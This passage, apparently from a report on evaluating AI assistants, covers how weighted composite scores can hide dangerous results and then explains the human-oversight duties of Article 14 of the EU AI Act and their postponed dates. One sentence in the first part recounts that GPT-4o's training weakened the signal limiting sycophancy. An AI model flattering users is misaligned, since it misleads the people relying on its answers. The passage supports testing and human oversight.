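When the measures are combined into a single score, the choice of weights can decide which version wins. Suppose version C scores 95 for completion, 20 for catching errors and 50 for understanding, while version D scores 85, 60 and 60. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, C wins by 83 to 80. With weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, D wins by 75 to 71. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, and a reader who sees only the totals can't tell how close the decision was.

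An average can also hide a dangerous result, since a payment agent could offset a terrible catch rate with speed. A combined score doesn't prevent gaming either, because a team can work on whichever component is easiest to raise. GPT-4o's training showed a similar weakness when an added signal reduced the influence of the one that had been limiting sycophancy.

The total time lost in the two-version example is also a combined score, but it is easier to defend than an index. Its weights are estimates of minutes lost, which the team can check against real errors and repairs, whereas nobody can check whether understanding should make up 10% or 20% of an index. The total still leaves out harms that are hard to express in minutes, such as a breach of privacy.

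A reasonable compromise is to set minimum standards first, for instance for the catch rate and for violations of the user's wishes, and then choose the version with the lowest total cost among those that meet them. The report should show every component beside the total. A weighted index with no natural unit is best used for rough monitoring, where a change prompts someone to look at the components.

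### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

For some assistants, the law will set part of the minimum. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The flight assistant isn't on the list.

The law requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text, which lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It contains no target rates and doesn't prescribe tests, but each ability corresponds to something a team can measure:

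| What overseers must be able to do | Evidence a team could collect |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions | Questions about what it will do in difficult cases, and planted malfunctions |
| Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on its output | Catch and false-alarm rates |
| Interpret its output correctly | Explanations in the overseer's own words |
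| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Trials in which overseers try to reject and undo wrong results |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt | A timed stop, followed by a check for half-finished actions |

The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

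Article 14 is about what people are able to do, so an override rate is weak evidence of compliance. Being aware of over-reliance is also weak protection, because a person can know about the tendency and still miss an error. A planted-error test therefore gives better evidence than a signed statement that the overseer has read about automation bias.

Companies can't avoid these duties by adding a human approval step. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, human involvement doesn't change whether a system counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines.

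Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it in July 2026. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these dates:

- December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring.
- August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.
- August 2, 2030 for providers and users of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Other systems already in use before the relevant 2027 or 2028 date have to comply only if their design changes significantly after it.

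McClune overstates her case when she complains that nobody says how the requirement for a human overseer will be enforced, since the Act provides for fines and requires member states to set penalties. But she is right that companies have little detail on how to provide one. A company that follows an official "harmonised standard" can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such standard, on quality management. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on a set of requirements that includes Article 14.

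Companies with an Annex III system therefore have about a year to prepare, without knowing exactly what evidence regulators will accept. They can already test whether overseers find errors, reject them and stop the system safely, and they can keep the results for each version.
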